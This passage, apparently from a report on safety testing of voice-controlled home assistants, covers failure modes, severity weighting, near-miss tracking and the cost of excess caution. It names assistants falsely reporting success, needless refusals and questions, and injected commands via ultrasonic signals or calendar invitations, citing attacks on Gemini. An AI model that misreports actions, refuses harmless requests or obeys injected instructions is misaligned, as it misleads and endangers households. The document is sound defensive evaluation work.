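|---|---|
| Loss of function | The heater stays off when someone asks for it |
| More than intended | It heats the room to 26 degrees instead of 20 |
| Less than intended | It stops after ten minutes instead of an hour |
| Intermittent | It keeps switching on and off |
| Incorrect direction | It turns on when someone asks to turn it off |
| When not requested | It starts after a remark about the weather |
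| Locked or stuck | It ignores every request to turn off |

The list of possible errors should also note the state of the home, because a heater that starts by mistake is more dangerous when everyone is out or asleep. Testers can then estimate the harm from each error and run the most tests on the worst ones. Lamps might need a few hundred test requests and ovens many thousands.

The requests should come from people of different ages and accents, including people with speech impairments, at different distances and with ordinary household noise. Some tests should include no request, only a television or a conversation near the device. Others should include commands from outsiders, such as a voice at the letterbox, a hidden ultrasonic signal or instructions in a calendar invitation.

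Spoken tests also reveal mistakes that written ones miss. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 voice systems on simulated calls in which the same words required a different response depending on the sound. In one call, a customer agrees to have a utility service disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the beeping, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway, and none applied the protection the rules require.

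The same method would work in a home. Testers could record "turn on the oven" spoken by an adult and then by a four-year-old, or "unlock the front door" with and without a stranger telling the person what to say. A text transcript would be the same in each pair. In Mangla's tests, the speech recognition program omitted 35 of 36 second voices from its transcript.

Mangla also counted opposite mistakes separately. The systems carried out the routine request 41 per cent of the time when the sound called for caution, and were needlessly cautious on 12 per cent of ordinary calls. A single accuracy score would not have shown which way they tended to err.

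A home assistant needs separate scores for wrong actions, missed actions, false success reports and needless refusals, which include needless questions about harmless requests.

One event can count towards two scores. If the front door stays unlocked and the assistant says it is locked, that is both a missed action and a false success report. To count needless refusals, testers have to include harmless versions of dangerous requests, such as a request to start an empty oven while someone is in the kitchen.

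Testers should also check that their scoring works. Chang and colleagues had their simulated robot do nothing, and the scoring never recorded harm. They then forced each dangerous scene to its end state, and the scoring recorded harm every time. A home test could run the same check with the heater off and then on.

### Recording near misses after release

No test covers everything that happens in millions of homes, so companies should keep counting mistakes after release. If one wrong heater start in 5,000 causes a fire, as in the example, thousands of harmless ones will usually come first. A company that records these near misses could find the fault before anyone gets hurt.

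Some near misses leave clear traces, such as a user saying "no, turn it off" seconds after a heater starts, or the heater's cut-off tripping. A record of the command, the device, the time and what happened next would often be enough to identify them, without keeping a recording of the conversation. A quick reversal does not prove that the assistant made a mistake, because people change their minds. But a sudden rise in reversals after an update would be a good reason to investigate.

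People don't reverse mistakes they don't notice, so reversals won't reveal these errors. To find them, a company could compare what the assistant reported with the actual state of the device, and ask some households the next day to confirm unusual actions.

The car industry has a public system for reporting defects. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, screens more than 30,000 complaints from vehicle owners a year, and manufacturers must report a defect once a recall is warranted. Researchers studying automated lane-centring systems searched these complaints for terms such as "Lane Assist" and reviewed 12 that concerned the technology. A similar database for home assistants would let researchers search for reports of heaters that turned on by themselves, but the EU's new duty to report security problems does not create one.

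### Who decides how bad a harm is

The severity weights are a matter of judgement. When Nassi, Cohen and Yair rated their attacks on Gemini for safety, they called switching off the lights in someone's home "moderate" but opening a window "severe", because a burglar could climb in. Someone who lives on the tenth floor and has trouble on the stairs might reverse that order.

Weighting errors by severity requires judgement, but so does using a plain accuracy score, which gives turning on the wrong lamp the same weight as starting a house fire. Few people would choose equal weights if they had to write them down. The EU guidelines let assessors change a severity category as long as they report the change, so others can dispute that decision rather than the whole result.

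A company can also test how much its weights matter. If the weight for a fire in the example falls from 1,000 to 100, Assistant B's expected harm is still about 19 times Assistant A's. If a fall, a burglary and a fire all count the same, it is about five times Assistant A's. People who disagree strongly about the weights can therefore still agree on which assistant is safer. If the ranking changes with the weights, the company should publish both results.

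### When caution does harm

An assistant that questions every request would take few wrong actions, but hardly anyone would want it. The experts interviewed for the bus study said frequent false alarms make drivers less willing to accept and trust an automated system.

Weighing errors by their consequences lets an assistant be less cautious about most requests, such as those about lamps, where it can act on its best guess. If only the riskiest 3 per cent of actions need confirmation, a household that makes 20 requests a day has to answer about four questions a week.

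Even four confirmation questions a week may be too many for someone who depends on voice control. Suppose that, for the 85-year-old man who cannot easily get out of bed, one failed heater request in 20 falls on a freezing night, nobody comes to help in half of those cases, and the resulting harm has a severity of 100. Each failed request then has an expected harm of 2.5, compared with 0.2 for a heater that starts by mistake. In his home, confirmation is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 12 unwanted starts for each wanted start it blocks.

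ISO/IEC warn designers that a measure against one risk must not create another intolerable risk. The man would be better off with a heater that limits its own temperature and starts the first time he asks.
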